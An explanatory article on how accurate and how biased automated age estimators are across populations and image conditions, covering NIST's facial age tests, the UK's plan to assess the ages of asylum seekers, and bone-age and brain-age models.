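Neurotechnology's first algorithm estimated that 84% of the 17-year-old West African men were 25 or older, an error of at least seven years. Its successor, submitted nine months later, cut that rate to 10%, but the rates for men from East Asia, South Asia and East Europe did not fall. The average rate for 17-year-olds, across both sexes and all six regions, fell from 35% to 17%. A buyer who looked only at that average would not have known that three groups had seen no improvement.

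West African men had the highest acceptance rate for 23 of the 33 algorithms, and East European men usually had the lowest. But Jumio's algorithm accepted East Europeans most often, and an early ROC algorithm accepted East Asians most often, at 12%. Regula's rates ranged only from 0% to 3%.

Age estimators generally err more on women than on men. Among people aged 14 to 17, 30 of the 33 algorithms had a higher false positive rate for girls than for boys. Regula accepted 7% of 17-year-old East African women but 0.3% of the men, and Yoti accepted 12% of East Asian women but 2% of the men. There were exceptions, such as Neurotechnology's first algorithm, which accepted 39% of East African women and 76% of the men. One Dermalog algorithm reversed the usual regional order for women, accepting 31% of East Europeans and 7% of West Africans. In its first results, published in 2024, NIST said the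 reasons for the higher errors on female faces were unknown.

### Results up to November 2026

The gaps have narrowed among the newest algorithms. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that Innovatrics had reduced its errors on East African faces, and that Cognitec had reduced its errors on those of East African women. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* reported that the Neurotechnology version NIST added in September was substantially more accurate overall than the company's earlier ones.

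NIST's edition of 6 November 2026 covers up to 61 algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* uses it to compare 12 groups (women and men from each of the six regions) at ages 14 to 52. For each algorithm, the analysis calculates an average bias (the typical size of a group's mean error) and a spread (the gap between the highest and lowest group mean errors).

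| Algorithm | Average bias (years) | Spread (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia-002 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Innovatrics-004 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Cognitec-001 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

No algorithm had a smaller spread than Innovatrics-004, yet its estimates were still about two years higher, relative to true age, for one group than for another. Part of this gap may be chance, because taking the highest and lowest of 12 measured averages exaggerates the difference. The figure is also an average over many ages, so the gap at 17 could be larger or smaller.

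Some updates still increase errors for one group. A new algorithm from the company Shufti had a lower average bias than its predecessor, but its spread grew from 2.5 to 3.3 years. On airport photographs, its false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 fell by more than half for men, to 2.9%, but rose to 13.8% for women. The best algorithm on those photographs, from Intellicheck, accepted 0.2% of underage men and 0.3% of underage women. Only one of the 61 algorithms, Idemia-003, stayed below 1% for both sexes on every type of photograph and at both age limits. That standard combines all regions, so an algorithm could meet it and still do badly on a small group.

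The direction of the errors affects adults too. In an earlier analysis of NIST's results, Biometric Update found that leading algorithms tend to overestimate the ages of East Africans, but show little bias or underestimate ages for East Europeans. At a challenge age of 25, the algorithms accepted an average of 70% of 24-year-old East African men and 51% of East European women of the same age. About half of these women, though legally adults, would have to show identification.

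### Why a bias of two years matters

A bias of two years has a large effect at a high threshold. Suppose that an algorithm's errors for 17-year-olds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years and a mean of b. The share who pass a threshold T is then

1 − Φ((T − 17 − b) / 3),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its mean.

| Mean error b (years) | MAE (years) | Pass a threshold of 25 | Pass a threshold of 18 |
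|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.9 | 0.04% | 16% |
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.4% | 37% |
| +2 | 2.9 | 2.3% | 63% |
| +4 | 4.3 | 9.1% | 84% |

If an estimator overestimates a group's ages by two years on average, its mean absolute error (MAE) for that group rises by only half a year, but six times as many of the group's 17-year-olds pass a threshold of 25. To pass, a 17-year-old must be overestimated by at least eight years, which is rare without the bias. With the bias, an error six years above the group's average error is enough. If the estimator instead underestimates ages by two years on average, the MAE is the same, but almost no 17-year-olds pass.

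A group can also have a high false positive rate without any bias. If the mean error is zero but the standard deviation is 4 years instead of 3, the share who pass at 25 is again 2.3%. Subtracting two years from each estimate would correct a two-year bias if the software knew which group a person belonged to, but it would not reduce the scatter. Readers can't distinguish the two problems from NIST's false positive rates alone, so the mean errors are useful.

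### Possible explanations

Label shift (a different mix of ages) can't explain the regional differences in false positive rates, because all the rates compared are for 17-year-olds. Four other explanations are possible, and they involve different kinds of shift.

| Explanation | Kind of shift |
|---|---|
| The training data contain few faces from the group | covariate shift, if a given face implies the same age everywhere |
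| Faces in the group age faster or slower | concept shift, unless the picture reveals the difference |
| People in the group wear more make-up | covariate shift if the make-up is visible in the picture, concept shift if it is not |
| Recorded birth dates are wrong more often | concept shift, because the same face has a different recorded age |

The best evidence about training comes from comparing versions of the same algorithm. Both of Neurotechnology's algorithms were tested on the same people, with the same recorded birth dates, so neither the way West African faces age nor errors in the records can explain why the false positive rate fell by 74 percentage points. The fall must have come from a change in the software, which means that most of the original error was avoidable.

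NIST doesn't ask developers what they changed, so the training data are a likely but unproven cause. Hanaoka and colleagues mention that face recognition software also makes more false matches for people from some regions, including West Africa, and that researchers attribute this to a shortage of such faces in training. For age estimation, Athar and colleagues studied Indian identity photographs and found a large gain from training on local pictures, though the local model may also have learned errors in the declared ages. Cognitec says it works on bias by diversifying its training data and changing the loss function.

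A shortage of training pictures could also explain why the errors for 17-year-olds are so often overestimates. The less precisely a network estimates age from a group's faces, the more its estimates shift towards the average age in its training data, which is usually well above 17. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the same algorithm underestimates the ages of the group's older members. If it overestimates the group at every age, the shift towards the average can't be the whole cause.

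People may also age at different rates. Sun, illness and hardship could make a 17-year-old in one population look like a 20-year-old in another, so a model that was accurate on the second population would overestimate ages in the first. Training pictures from the first population would help if the network could tell the two populations apart and learn a separate relation between appearance and age for each. But a face may indicate ancestry without indicating whether the person grew up in poverty, and more pictures can't remove an error that depends on something the pictures don't show.

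Age estimators can misjudge the same person's age in photographs taken over many years. The American artist Noah Kalina, whose birth date is known, has photographed himself every day since 2000. Hanaoka and colleagues ran six algorithms on nearly 2,000 of these pictures, and all six overestimated his age, typically by about five years. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was his face or something else in the pictures. Results from one man are weak evidence about populations, but an error like this would not average out over more photographs.

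Algorithms can overcome any real differences in ageing among the people in NIST's immigration photographs, since several accepted no more than 4% of the men from any region. They may not be able to do so for people who have recently lived through war or hunger.

Cosmetics could contribute to the gap between women and men, because make-up can make a teenager look older. NIST's test doesn't measure this effect. Cosmetics can't be the only cause of the gap, because Neurotechnology's first algorithm accepted about twice as many East African men as women. A direct test would compare photographs of the same people with and without make-up, much as NIST has done for travellers with and without glasses.

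Wrong birth dates can make an accurate algorithm look biased. Suppose 5% of the people recorded as 17 were really 25. An unbiased algorithm whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 years would accept half of them, along with 0.4% of the true 17-year-olds. Its measured false positive rate would be 2.9%, close to Regula's 3% for West African men. A few wrong dates could therefore produce differences as small as those that remain among the best algorithms, but not a rate of 84%. This calculation doesn't show that the records are wrong.

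The same equipment may not photograph everyone equally well. Hanaoka and colleagues note that researchers have linked skin tone to missed matches in face recognition, and attributed the link to difficulties with photography. Some of the apparent effect of population on age estimates could therefore come from exposure or contrast.

On this evidence, the very large gaps come mainly from the software and are avoidable. The remaining gaps of a few percentage points have unknown causes, and better training may not remove them all.

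### Asylum seekers whose age is in dispute

The British government plans to use facial age estimation on people who arrive without documents and say they are children. Jha (2026) explains in *Classified Before Heard* that officials must currently treat such a person as a child unless two officers independently decide that their appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that they are "significantly over 18". No social worker takes part in this first decision, and the only way to challenge it is judicial review. Anyone the officers class as an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult present at interviews.

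The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, announced its plan on 29 May 2026. LBC's *AI face-scanning tool to check age of asylum seekers* reports that the ministry awarded a £322,000 contract to the IT company Akhter Computers, with Cognitec as a subcontractor. *UK to use AI to flag adult migrants allegedly posing as children* (Solmaz, 2026) reports that officials expect to try the software on live cases at Dover before introducing it more widely in mid-2027. In early November 2026, Jha still reported that testing was due to run through 2026, with use at the border planned for 2027.

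Officers make many mistakes when they first assess age. They carried out 6,420 initial assessments in the year to March 2026 and judged 43% of the people to be adults. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that later assessments found that 326 (17%) of the 1,885 people classed as adults in the second half of 2025 were children. The true share may be higher, because 377 people were still waiting for a decision and others had no second assessment. Ministers are more concerned about adults who pass as children and are housed with them.

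Whether software would do better is disputed. The Home Office says early tests showed "promising performance and accuracy". In June 2026, however, the investigative organisation Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of a leaked Home Office evaluation. According to Jha, the system in that evaluation classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults when given the lower-quality pictures typical at borders. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* adds that the Home Office's own figures put the MAE for girls from sub-Saharan Africa at 4.6 years. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan, partly because of the poorer results for Africans.

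In NIST's test, the algorithm that Cognitec submitted in April 2026 classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as over 18. Cognitec replied that every algorithm in the test shows demographic differences, and that its own bias is low for software of similar accuracy. NIST's November results are consistent with that reply, since the algorithm had the third-lowest average bias of all.

These findings are compatible because a bias that lets few teenagers through at a challenge age of 25 can be enough to misclassify most of a group at a threshold of 18. If an algorithm's errors had a standard deviation of 3 years and no bias, it would estimate that 25% of people who are exactly 16 are 18 or over. An upward bias of 2 years would raise that share to 50%. The officers' current test requires someone to look significantly older than 18, so the share of children who lose protection would depend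 on how much weight officers give to an estimate only slightly above that age.

NIST's photographs also don't fully represent the people who arrive at Dover. Many of these arrivals come from Afghanistan, Sudan and Eritrea, and NIST (2026) includes the first two countries in its regional comparisons but not Eritrea. The people in NIST's immigration photographs were attending an office interview, whereas many of those at Dover have just crossed the Channel in a small boat. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a human rights charity, argues that trauma, malnutrition and exhaustion change how old a young person looks. This is plausible, but the size of the effect on the software's estimates is unknown.

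Besides criticising the software's accuracy, Jha argues that an estimate given at the first decision can determine which system a person enters before a lawyer or social worker is involved. She adds that most rules for high-risk AI don't apply to the tool because the government describes it as merely assistive.

A live trial at Dover could not by itself show how accurate the software is, because the software is meant for people with no reliable proof of age. In most cases, the trial could compare the software's estimates only with the judgements of officers and social workers, which may also be wrong.

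## How do image conditions change the estimated age?

An age estimator can give the same person ages several years apart when only the camera, the light or the expression has changed. For certain groups, some algorithms give ages about four years higher from border webcam pictures than from office photographs of the same people, while other algorithms give lower ages. Poor pictures can therefore bias the estimates as well as add random error, and the bias can differ between populations.

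### Lost detail and unfamiliar appearance

Different image conditions alter different cues that a network uses to estimate age, such as fine lines, skin texture, jaw and cheek contours, and facial proportions.

| Condition | Main effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| Low resolution | leaves too few pixels for fine lines and skin texture |
| Blur | smooths over lines and pores |
| Compression | discards fine detail and can add false edges |
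| Lighting | deepens the shadows in lines if it comes from the side, hides them if the face is too dark |
| Turned head | hides one side of the face and narrows its proportions |
| Short distance to the lens | enlarges the nose relative to the ears |
| Expression | creases the skin around the eyes and mouth |
| Glasses | cover part of the skin around the eyes and can add reflections |

The lens effect occurs because an object's size in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. If the ears are 12 cm behind the tip of the nose, a phone held 30 cm from the nose makes the nose look 40% larger relative to the ears. A camera 1.5 metres away makes it look only 8% larger.

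Some of these changes destroy information. Suppose blur has removed the facial lines that would distinguish a 17-year-old from a 23-year-old, so a picture is equally likely to show either. Whatever age the network returns, its average error on such pictures is at least three years. More training can't lower that minimum, though it can change which of the two ages the network estimates less accurately.

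Other changes leave the information in place but make it look unfamiliar. A warm lamp changes the colour of the skin without hiding its lines, so a network can learn from examples to allow for it. Many conditions both remove some information and make the rest look unfamiliar. Training can't recover the cheek hidden by a turned head, but training on turned heads can still help the network use the other cheek.

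Researchers could separate the effect of lost detail from that of unfamiliarity by training a second network on the new kind of picture, just as they could separate unfamiliarity from difficulty in the photo collections. Suppose a network trained on sharp pictures has an error of 3 years on sharp pictures and 7 on blurred ones, and a network trained on blurred pictures has an error of 4 on blurred ones. Lost detail then accounts for about one of the four extra years, and unfamiliarity for the other three.

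Face recognition networks now cope well with changes in pose, light and expression, thanks to varied training pictures and data augmentation. Hanaoka and colleagues doubt that age estimators can simply use the same approach, because a person's age changes while their identity stays the same. Blur, for example, makes skin look smoother, which is also a sign of youth.

### Errors on four types of photograph

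The four types of photograph in NIST's test differ in quality. Mugshots and immigration office photographs come from standard equipment with controlled lighting. Most visa photographs were taken live, but a minority are pictures of paper prints. Border officers point a webcam at travellers under time pressure, so heads are often turned, by up to 45 degrees. A bright background can also leave the face too dark. The eyes are on average 38 pixels apart in the border photographs and 69 in the visa photographs.

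The table gives the MAE in years for people aged 18 to 24.

| Algorithm | Mugshots | Office | Visa | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula-000 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Cognitec-000 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Yoti-003 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Jumio-000 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Unissey-001 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Inbut-000 (Brno University of Technology) | 2.8 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 3.2 |

Of the 33 algorithms, 24 had a higher error on border pictures than on mugshots, and six had a lower one. Jumio's algorithm failed to process 4.3% of the border pictures, and its error would probably be higher if it had processed them all. The Brno algorithm did far worse on visa photographs than on the lower-resolution border pictures, so low resolution can't be the main reason for its failure.

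Visa applicants, travellers and people under arrest are different populations, so these differences do not reflect image quality alone. The mugshot records also give only the year of birth, so the true ages are known less exactly.

### The same people at the border and in an office

Hanaoka and colleagues removed most of this problem by comparing border and office photographs of the same people, aged 14 to 36, taken no more than two years apart. For each person, they subtracted the signed error on the office photograph from that on the border photograph. A positive result means the border photograph gave a higher estimate, relative to the person's true age, than the office photograph did.

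They calculated the median change separately for women and men from each of the six regions. The table shows the lowest and highest of these 12 medians, in years, for each of the five algorithms.

| Algorithm | Lowest median change | Highest median change |
|---|---|---|
| Regula-000 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| Yoti-003 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Unissey-001 | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| Dermalog-001 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| Youverse-000 | −1.2 | +4.0 |

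Dermalog's estimates for East African women rose by a median of 3.9 years, although they fell for 24% of the women. In the earlier bell-curve example, a bias of about that size let more than twenty times as many 17-year-olds pass a challenge age of 25.

Youverse's algorithm is the clearest sign that poor pictures can affect some populations more than others. The border pictures lowered its estimates for one group by about a year and raised them for another by four. A buyer who tested it only on office photographs would miss this difference. One possible cause is under-exposure of darker faces, and the webcams may also have captured some groups under worse conditions than others. Hanaoka and colleagues did not relate the errors to measured exposure, sharpness or head angle.

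Regula's medians changed little on the same kinds of picture, which suggests that the large biases of other algorithms come mostly from their software and not from detail that the webcam failed to record. However, errors can grow even when the median barely changes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Yoti's medians stayed within about a year of zero, yet its MAE for people aged 18 to 24 was a year higher on border pictures than on office ones.

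### With and without glasses

Hanaoka and colleagues also compared 16,677 pairs of border pictures of 9,181 people, again aged 14 to 36. Each pair showed the same person with and without glasses, in pictures taken within about three months of each other. Another program had sorted the pictures by whether the person wore glasses, so a few may be in the wrong group.

Whether glasses raised or lowered the estimated age depended on the algorithm. Dermalog-001 and Incode-000 overestimated the ages of both sexes more when they wore glasses, and Yoti-001 did so only for women. ROC-000 overestimated ages more without glasses. Neurotechnology-000 and Unissey-001 substantially underestimated the ages of people who wore them.

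Training data may explain why glasses produce such consistent shifts in opposite directions. If older people in a collection wear glasses more often, a network trained on it can learn to associate glasses with a higher age. If glasses are common among students in the collection, the network could learn to associate them with a lower age. If glasses mainly hid useful skin, estimates would probably be less precise but wouldn't shift so consistently. NIST's closed-box test can't confirm the training-data explanation.

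### From one moment to the next

Age estimates can vary between images of the same person taken within a minute. Patrick Grother, one of the NIST researchers, filmed himself with a phone for 60 seconds, and the team ran the algorithms on each of 1,688 frames. The estimates varied considerably while he was almost motionless, and more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They tended to be higher in the first half of the video, when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

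Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits show similar variation over longer periods. His estimated age changed by an average of one to three years from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm, when it should have risen by 1/365 of a year. Kalina holds the camera in much the same way each day, so Hanaoka and colleagues attribute the short-term changes to clothing, hair, room lighting and sensor noise.

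To measure this noise for more people, NIST uses 30-second videos of 482 people looking straight at the camera. An algorithm's noise is the average absolute difference between its estimate for each frame and its average estimate for that person's video. This doesn't measure accuracy, since an algorithm that always returned 40 would have no noise.

A second set of videos shows 29 people turning their heads to each side, by at most 30 to 60 degrees. The researchers compare each frame's estimate with the person's average when facing forwards and fit the equation

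size of the difference = u · sin(angle of the head) + remaining error.

The number u is the extra difference expected at 90 degrees. If u were 6 years, turning the head 30 degrees would change the estimate by about 3 years, and turning it 60 degrees would change it by about 5. The equation gives only the size of the change, not whether turning makes people seem older or younger. Few heads were turned more than 60 degrees, so the value at 90 is an extrapolation.

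Averaging several frames reduces momentary noise, but not a steady effect such as glasses or a dim room. Allowing repeated attempts can make noise a bigger problem for an age check, because a minor needs only one high estimate to pass. Suppose a 17-year-old's estimates average 22, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years between pictures. One picture has a 2.3% chance of reaching a challenge age of 25, but with ten independent pictures, the chance that at least one reaches it is 21%. NIST's false positive rates don't cover such retries.

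### How many pixels are enough?

Paplhám and Franc measured the effect of resolution on six public collections, each time testing on new people from the same collection. The table gives the MAE in years for square pictures of three sizes.

| Collection | 64 pixels a side | 128 pixels | 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH | 3.33 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| AFAD | 3.36 | 3.25 | 3.14 |
| CACD2000 | 5.01 | 4.55 | 3.96 |
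| UTKFace | 5.83 | 4.81 | 4.38 |
| AgeDB | 8.43 | 6.90 | 5.81 |
| CLAP2016 | 11.34 | 5.90 | 4.49 |

More pixels reduced the error on every collection. Increasing the image size from 64 to 256 pixels a side cut the error by half a year on MORPH's mugshots and by almost seven years on CLAP2016. If a head fills the picture as it does in NIST's visa photographs, an image 64 pixels a side has about 17 pixels between the eyes, less than half as many as the border pictures have.

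Lost detail probably doesn't explain the whole jump in error on CLAP2016, because networks could still estimate ages from 64-pixel mugshots with an average error of 3.33 years. Paplhám and Franc seem to have trained a separate network for each image size, though they don't say so outright. CLAP2016's pictures are varied, and there may be too few of them for a network to learn which cues remain when the pictures are small. MORPH has more pictures, and its mugshots are more alike.

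Cropping out part of the head mattered less. A tight crop around the eyes and mouth gave the highest error on all six collections, but that error was only 0.06 to 0.57 years higher than with the best crop.

NIST instead groups photographs by the number of pixels between the eyes. Biometric Update reports that in the November 2026 edition, Yoti's newest algorithm had the lowest error in this test, at 1.7 years, followed by Idemia's and ROC's at 1.8. Paravision reduced the gap between its best and worst resolution groups from 1.0 year to 0.1. A new algorithm can't restore missing pixels, so most of the earlier gap must have been due to the software.

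The test uses only booking photographs of white men aged 18 to 30, so that differences in sex, ethnicity or age aren't mistaken for an effect of resolution. But the results don't show how resolution affects age estimates for women, teenagers or other ethnic groups, whose photographs may lose different cues. The restriction also presumably depends on the race labels in arrest records, which Hanaoka and colleagues considered too unreliable to use in their own comparisons.

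### Are phone selfies better than NIST's photographs?

Developers argue that NIST's photographs make their products look worse than they are. Yoti, which trains its models mainly on close-cropped selfies, says the eyes are typically about 150 pixels apart in its live checks, twice the average in NIST's visa photographs and four times the average in its border photographs. Robin Tombs, Yoti's chief executive, says that its software "ranks highest in independent testing on phone captured selfie images". Biometric Update points out that NIST's resolution test uses booking photographs, so Yoti's first place in that test does not support his claim.

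The argument has some merit. The Yoti algorithm in the table of photo types had an MAE of 2.4 years on mugshots and 4.3 on border pictures, so its error varies with the source of the pictures. A company whose customers all use recent phones has little reason to choose an algorithm by its results on pictures from old webcams.

Yoti's own test gives much lower false positive rates than NIST's. Yoti reports that 0.04% of people aged 14 to 17 in its selfies pass a threshold of 25. On NIST's office photographs, an earlier Yoti algorithm accepted 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls in that age range. The algorithms, the people and probably the mix of ages differ, so better pictures may explain only part of the gap. Yoti's selfies also resemble its training data, so its test is closer to in-distribution.

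Good selfies do not guarantee accurate estimates either. Kalina's pictures are sharp, frontal and consistent, yet the MAE on them ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years across the 33 algorithms. But his pictures and NIST's phone video each show only one person, so neither is enough to establish how accurate the algorithms are on selfies from the public. Real users may also hold the phone at an angle, sit in the dark or have an old camera. A teenager who wants to pass an age check also has a reason to look for conditions that raise the estimate.

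## Do X-ray and brain-scan age estimators fail in the same way?

Age estimators that use hand X-rays or brain scans fail for many of the same reasons as those that use faces. Their errors change with the equipment and the population, and how much they change depends on the software. But while a gap between the estimated and true age of a face is just a mistake, a gap in a child's bones or an adult's brain may be a sign of delayed growth or disease. Doctors look for such gaps, so they can mistake the effect of a different scanner or population for a sign of illness.

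### What bone age measures

Much of a young child's hand is still cartilage, which hardly shows on an X-ray. As the child grows, the small bones of the wrist appear one after another, and the gaps near the ends of the finger bones narrow and close. A child's bone age is the age at which children in a reference group typically reached the same stage. According to *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders*, a delayed bone age can be a sign of malnutrition or a hormone disorder, and an advanced one can be a sign of early puberty.

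Radiologists often estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray with the standard images in the Greulich and Pyle atlas. These images come mainly from white, upper-middle-class children who took part in an Ohio study between 1931 and 1942 (Somasundaram, Ayyala and colleagues, 2026, *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models*).

In 2017, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released about 14,000 hand X-rays with radiologists' bone-age readings and held a contest to predict them. Radiopaedia's *bone age assessment* reports that the winner's estimates differed from the average reading of a panel of radiologists by an average of 4.3 months.

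The correct answer in these X-ray data is the radiologist's reading of bone age, not the child's calendar age. If a ten-year-old's bones match those of a typical twelve-year-old in the atlas, a perfect model returns 12. In a new population, researchers therefore have to check both whether the model agrees with radiologists and whether healthy children mature at the same ages as the children in the atlas.

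### Tests against radiologists' readings

Bone-age models have often performed well on X-rays from new collections. Researchers at the University of Maryland tested the contest-winning model from the company 16Bit on 1,202 X-rays from the Digital Hand Atlas, a separate collection. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reports that the model's error on these X-rays did not differ significantly from its error on 1,425 contest images. An open-source model, described in *Deeplasia*, had an average error of 5.8 months on the Digital Hand Atlas and 6.0 months on a German collection in which most of the children had genetic disorders.

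Deeplasia was less accurate in the country of Georgia. *Population-specific calibration and validation of an open-source bone age AI* compared its estimates with the readings of seven local doctors and found that they were too high by an average of 2.9 months for girls and 5.4 months for boys. The researchers used 121 X-rays to fit a straight-line correction for each sex. On 260 other X-rays, the correction reduced the average bias to almost zero for girls and 0.6 months for boys, but the average size of the error fell only from 6.6 to 5.7 months.

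If the model and the doctors use the same standard, early maturity can't explain the Georgian bias, because it would raise the doctors' readings as well. The model and the doctors must then have judged the same bones differently. The correction brings the model into line with the local doctors, including any consistent errors they make.

Serpa, Elias Neto and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation*, compared a model with a radiologist's atlas readings in São Paulo. Lotfi, Abolpour and colleagues (2025), in *Potential of Artificial Intelligence for Bone Age Assessment in Iranian Children*, made the same comparison with two radiologists' readings. A model can pass such a test even if the atlas doesn't fit the local children, because the radiologists' readings would be off by the same amount. Pape, Pfäffle and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation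 of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment*, tested Deeplasia in Leipzig against both bone age and calendar age, using two separate groups of patients. None of these studies tested children living in Africa.

### Rotated, dimmed and inverted X-rays

The Maryland researchers also altered the X-rays to imitate differences in how hospitals produce and process them. When they turned the images upside down, the 16Bit model's average error rose from 6.9 to 45.2 months. Its average estimate of bone age fell from 135 to 98 months, or from about eleven years to eight.

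Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, report that flipping the image, changing its brightness or contrast, inverting its pixels and lowering its resolution also made the model less accurate. Many of these changes increased the number of clinically significant errors, which move a child between the categories of delayed, normal and advanced development. The boundaries lie two standard deviations above and below the child's calendar age. Adding a radiographer's left or right marker had no significant effect.

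An upside-down X-ray contains all the original detail, so its unfamiliar orientation must have caused the errors. Software that first turned every hand upright could prevent them. A 16Bit representative asked how common such images are. One of the researchers replied that some of the alterations were extreme, but that hospitals do produce rotated and over-bright X-rays and that milder changes also caused errors.

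*Iterations on a Classic* (2024) reports an average error of 5.6 months for a model trained on randomly rotated, flipped, shifted and noisy X-rays. The researchers tested it on X-rays altered in the same ways, so the result doesn't show how it would handle other kinds of alteration.

### Healthy children whose bones look too old

Somasundaram and colleagues carried out the second check on 7,189 children aged 2 to 18 at a hospital in Cincinnati. Doctors had X-rayed the children's hands after an injury and found nothing abnormal. The researchers ran three models trained on the RSNA images and compared the estimates with the children's calendar ages. The table gives the average bias in months and, for comparison, the bias against radiologists' readings on 200 RSNA test images.

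| Model | RSNA test | All children | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati Children's | +0.9 | +3.2 | +2.4 | +5.3 | +8.2 |
| MedImageInsight | +3.7 | +4.6 | +4.0 | +6.2 | +10.2 |
| Stanford | 0.0 | +7.0 | +6.2 | +9.3 | +11.8 |

Somasundaram and colleagues attribute the overestimates mainly to children now maturing earlier than those in the atlas. Girls in the United States now have their first period earlier than those born in the 1950s and 1960s did, which supports this explanation. But the software must also contribute, because the three models' averages for the same X-rays differ by almost four months. Most of MedImageInsight's bias was already present on the RSNA images.

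The differences between groups are more consistent. All three models gave estimates two to three months higher, relative to calendar age, for Black children than for white children, and about five months higher for Hispanic than for non-Hispanic children. The study included only 216 Hispanic children, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The children may mature earlier, or the models may share a fault from their common training data. Radiologists' readings of the same X-rays could help distinguish these explanations.

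If today's children do mature earlier, the relation between an X-ray and calendar age has changed, but the relation between an X-ray and its atlas reading has not. This is therefore a concept shift only for models meant to predict calendar age.

Even a modest bias can change how many healthy children seem to have a growth problem. Suppose the difference between bone age and calendar age follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months, and doctors investigate any child more than 24 months from the average.

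| Average bias | Healthy children classed as advanced | Healthy children classed as delayed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| +7 months | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| +12 months | 16% | 0.1% |

The same bias can hide a real delay. With a seven-month bias, a child whose bones are 28 months behind would seem only 21 months behind and be classed as normal.

Subtracting each group's average bias would reduce such errors if the difference is harmless, but it could also hide a health problem common in the group. Obesity, for example, may bring puberty forward, and Somasundaram and colleagues had no data on the children's weight.

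Individual children also vary much more than these averages. The Cincinnati model's estimates for 95% of children were expected to fall between 24 months below and 30 months above their calendar age, so a hand X-ray could not establish whether a young asylum seeker is 17 or 18.

### What brain age measures

A brain-age model estimates a person's age from a brain scan, usually a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function in Asian children* describes how researchers have traditionally used software to measure features such as the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They then train a model on people with normal cognition to predict calendar age from these measurements. Newer neural networks can learn directly from the scans.

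The brain-age gap is the estimated age minus the calendar age, and researchers treat a positive gap as a possible sign of disease. A model that predicted calendar age perfectly would be useless for this purpose, because everyone's gap would be zero. In practice, the gap combines several effects:

gap = effect of the person's health + effect of the scanner + the model's bias for similar people + random error.

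A single scan gives only the total gap between estimated and actual age. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* (Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce, 2026) confirmed that the average gap is larger in people with Alzheimer's disease than in people with normal cognition. However, the gap may add little to simpler measurements. *Prediction of brain age using structural magnetic resonance imaging* (Dörfel, Ozenne and colleagues, 2025) found that six brain-age packages separated healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's about as well as grey matter volume did.

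### How accurate are the packages on outside data?

Dörfel, Arenas-Gomez and colleagues (2023) compared six packages and found mean absolute errors from 3.6 years for Pyment to 9.5 for ENIGMA. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce later tested four packages on datasets from the United States, Argentina, Canada and Poland. The table compares the errors they measured in people with normal cognition, averaged with equal weight for each dataset, with previously reported errors for the same packages.

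| Package | Error reported earlier (years) | Error on the four datasets (years) |
|---|---|---|
| BrainAgeNeXt | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Pyment | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| DeepBrainNet | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| ENIGMA | 6.7 | 12.4 |

Differences in age explained most of the variation in the datasets' average gaps, which fits the pull towards the training average. ENIGMA's training data stopped at age 75, while the American participants were as old as 95. The researchers also had to replace one of DeepBrainNet's recommended image-processing programs, which may have increased its error.

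### One brain, three scanners

Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*, measured the effect of the scanner directly. They scanned 30 people with multiple sclerosis and 10 healthy people twice on each of three machines. Each person's six scans took place within four hours, too short a time for a brain to age noticeably.

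From the variation between scans, they calculated the smallest detectable change:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 · √2 · standard error of one measurement.

If nothing has changed in the brain, two estimates should differ by more than this only about 5% of the time.

| Model | Same scanner (years) | Different scanners (years) |
|---|---|---|
| brainageR | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| MIDI | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| DeepBrainNet | 2.4 | 22.7 |

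In the same study, the average gap measured with brainageR and DeepBrainNet was four to five years larger in people with multiple sclerosis than in healthy people. A patient who moves to another scanner could therefore seem to improve or decline by more than the average effect of the disease. Most of the variation comes from differences between the machines. For example, DeepBrainNet's estimates were consistently lower on the GE scanner than on the two Siemens scanners.

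### A gap of eight years in healthy people

A site effect can look like disease. In *Contributing factors to advanced brain aging in depression and anxiety disorders*, the ENIGMA model overestimated age by an average of 10.9 years in patients and 8.2 years in the healthy comparison group. The measured cortex was thinner in this study than in healthy people of the same age in the model's training data, whose scans came from other machines. Because the cortex thins with age, the thinner measurements led the model to overestimate age in both groups.

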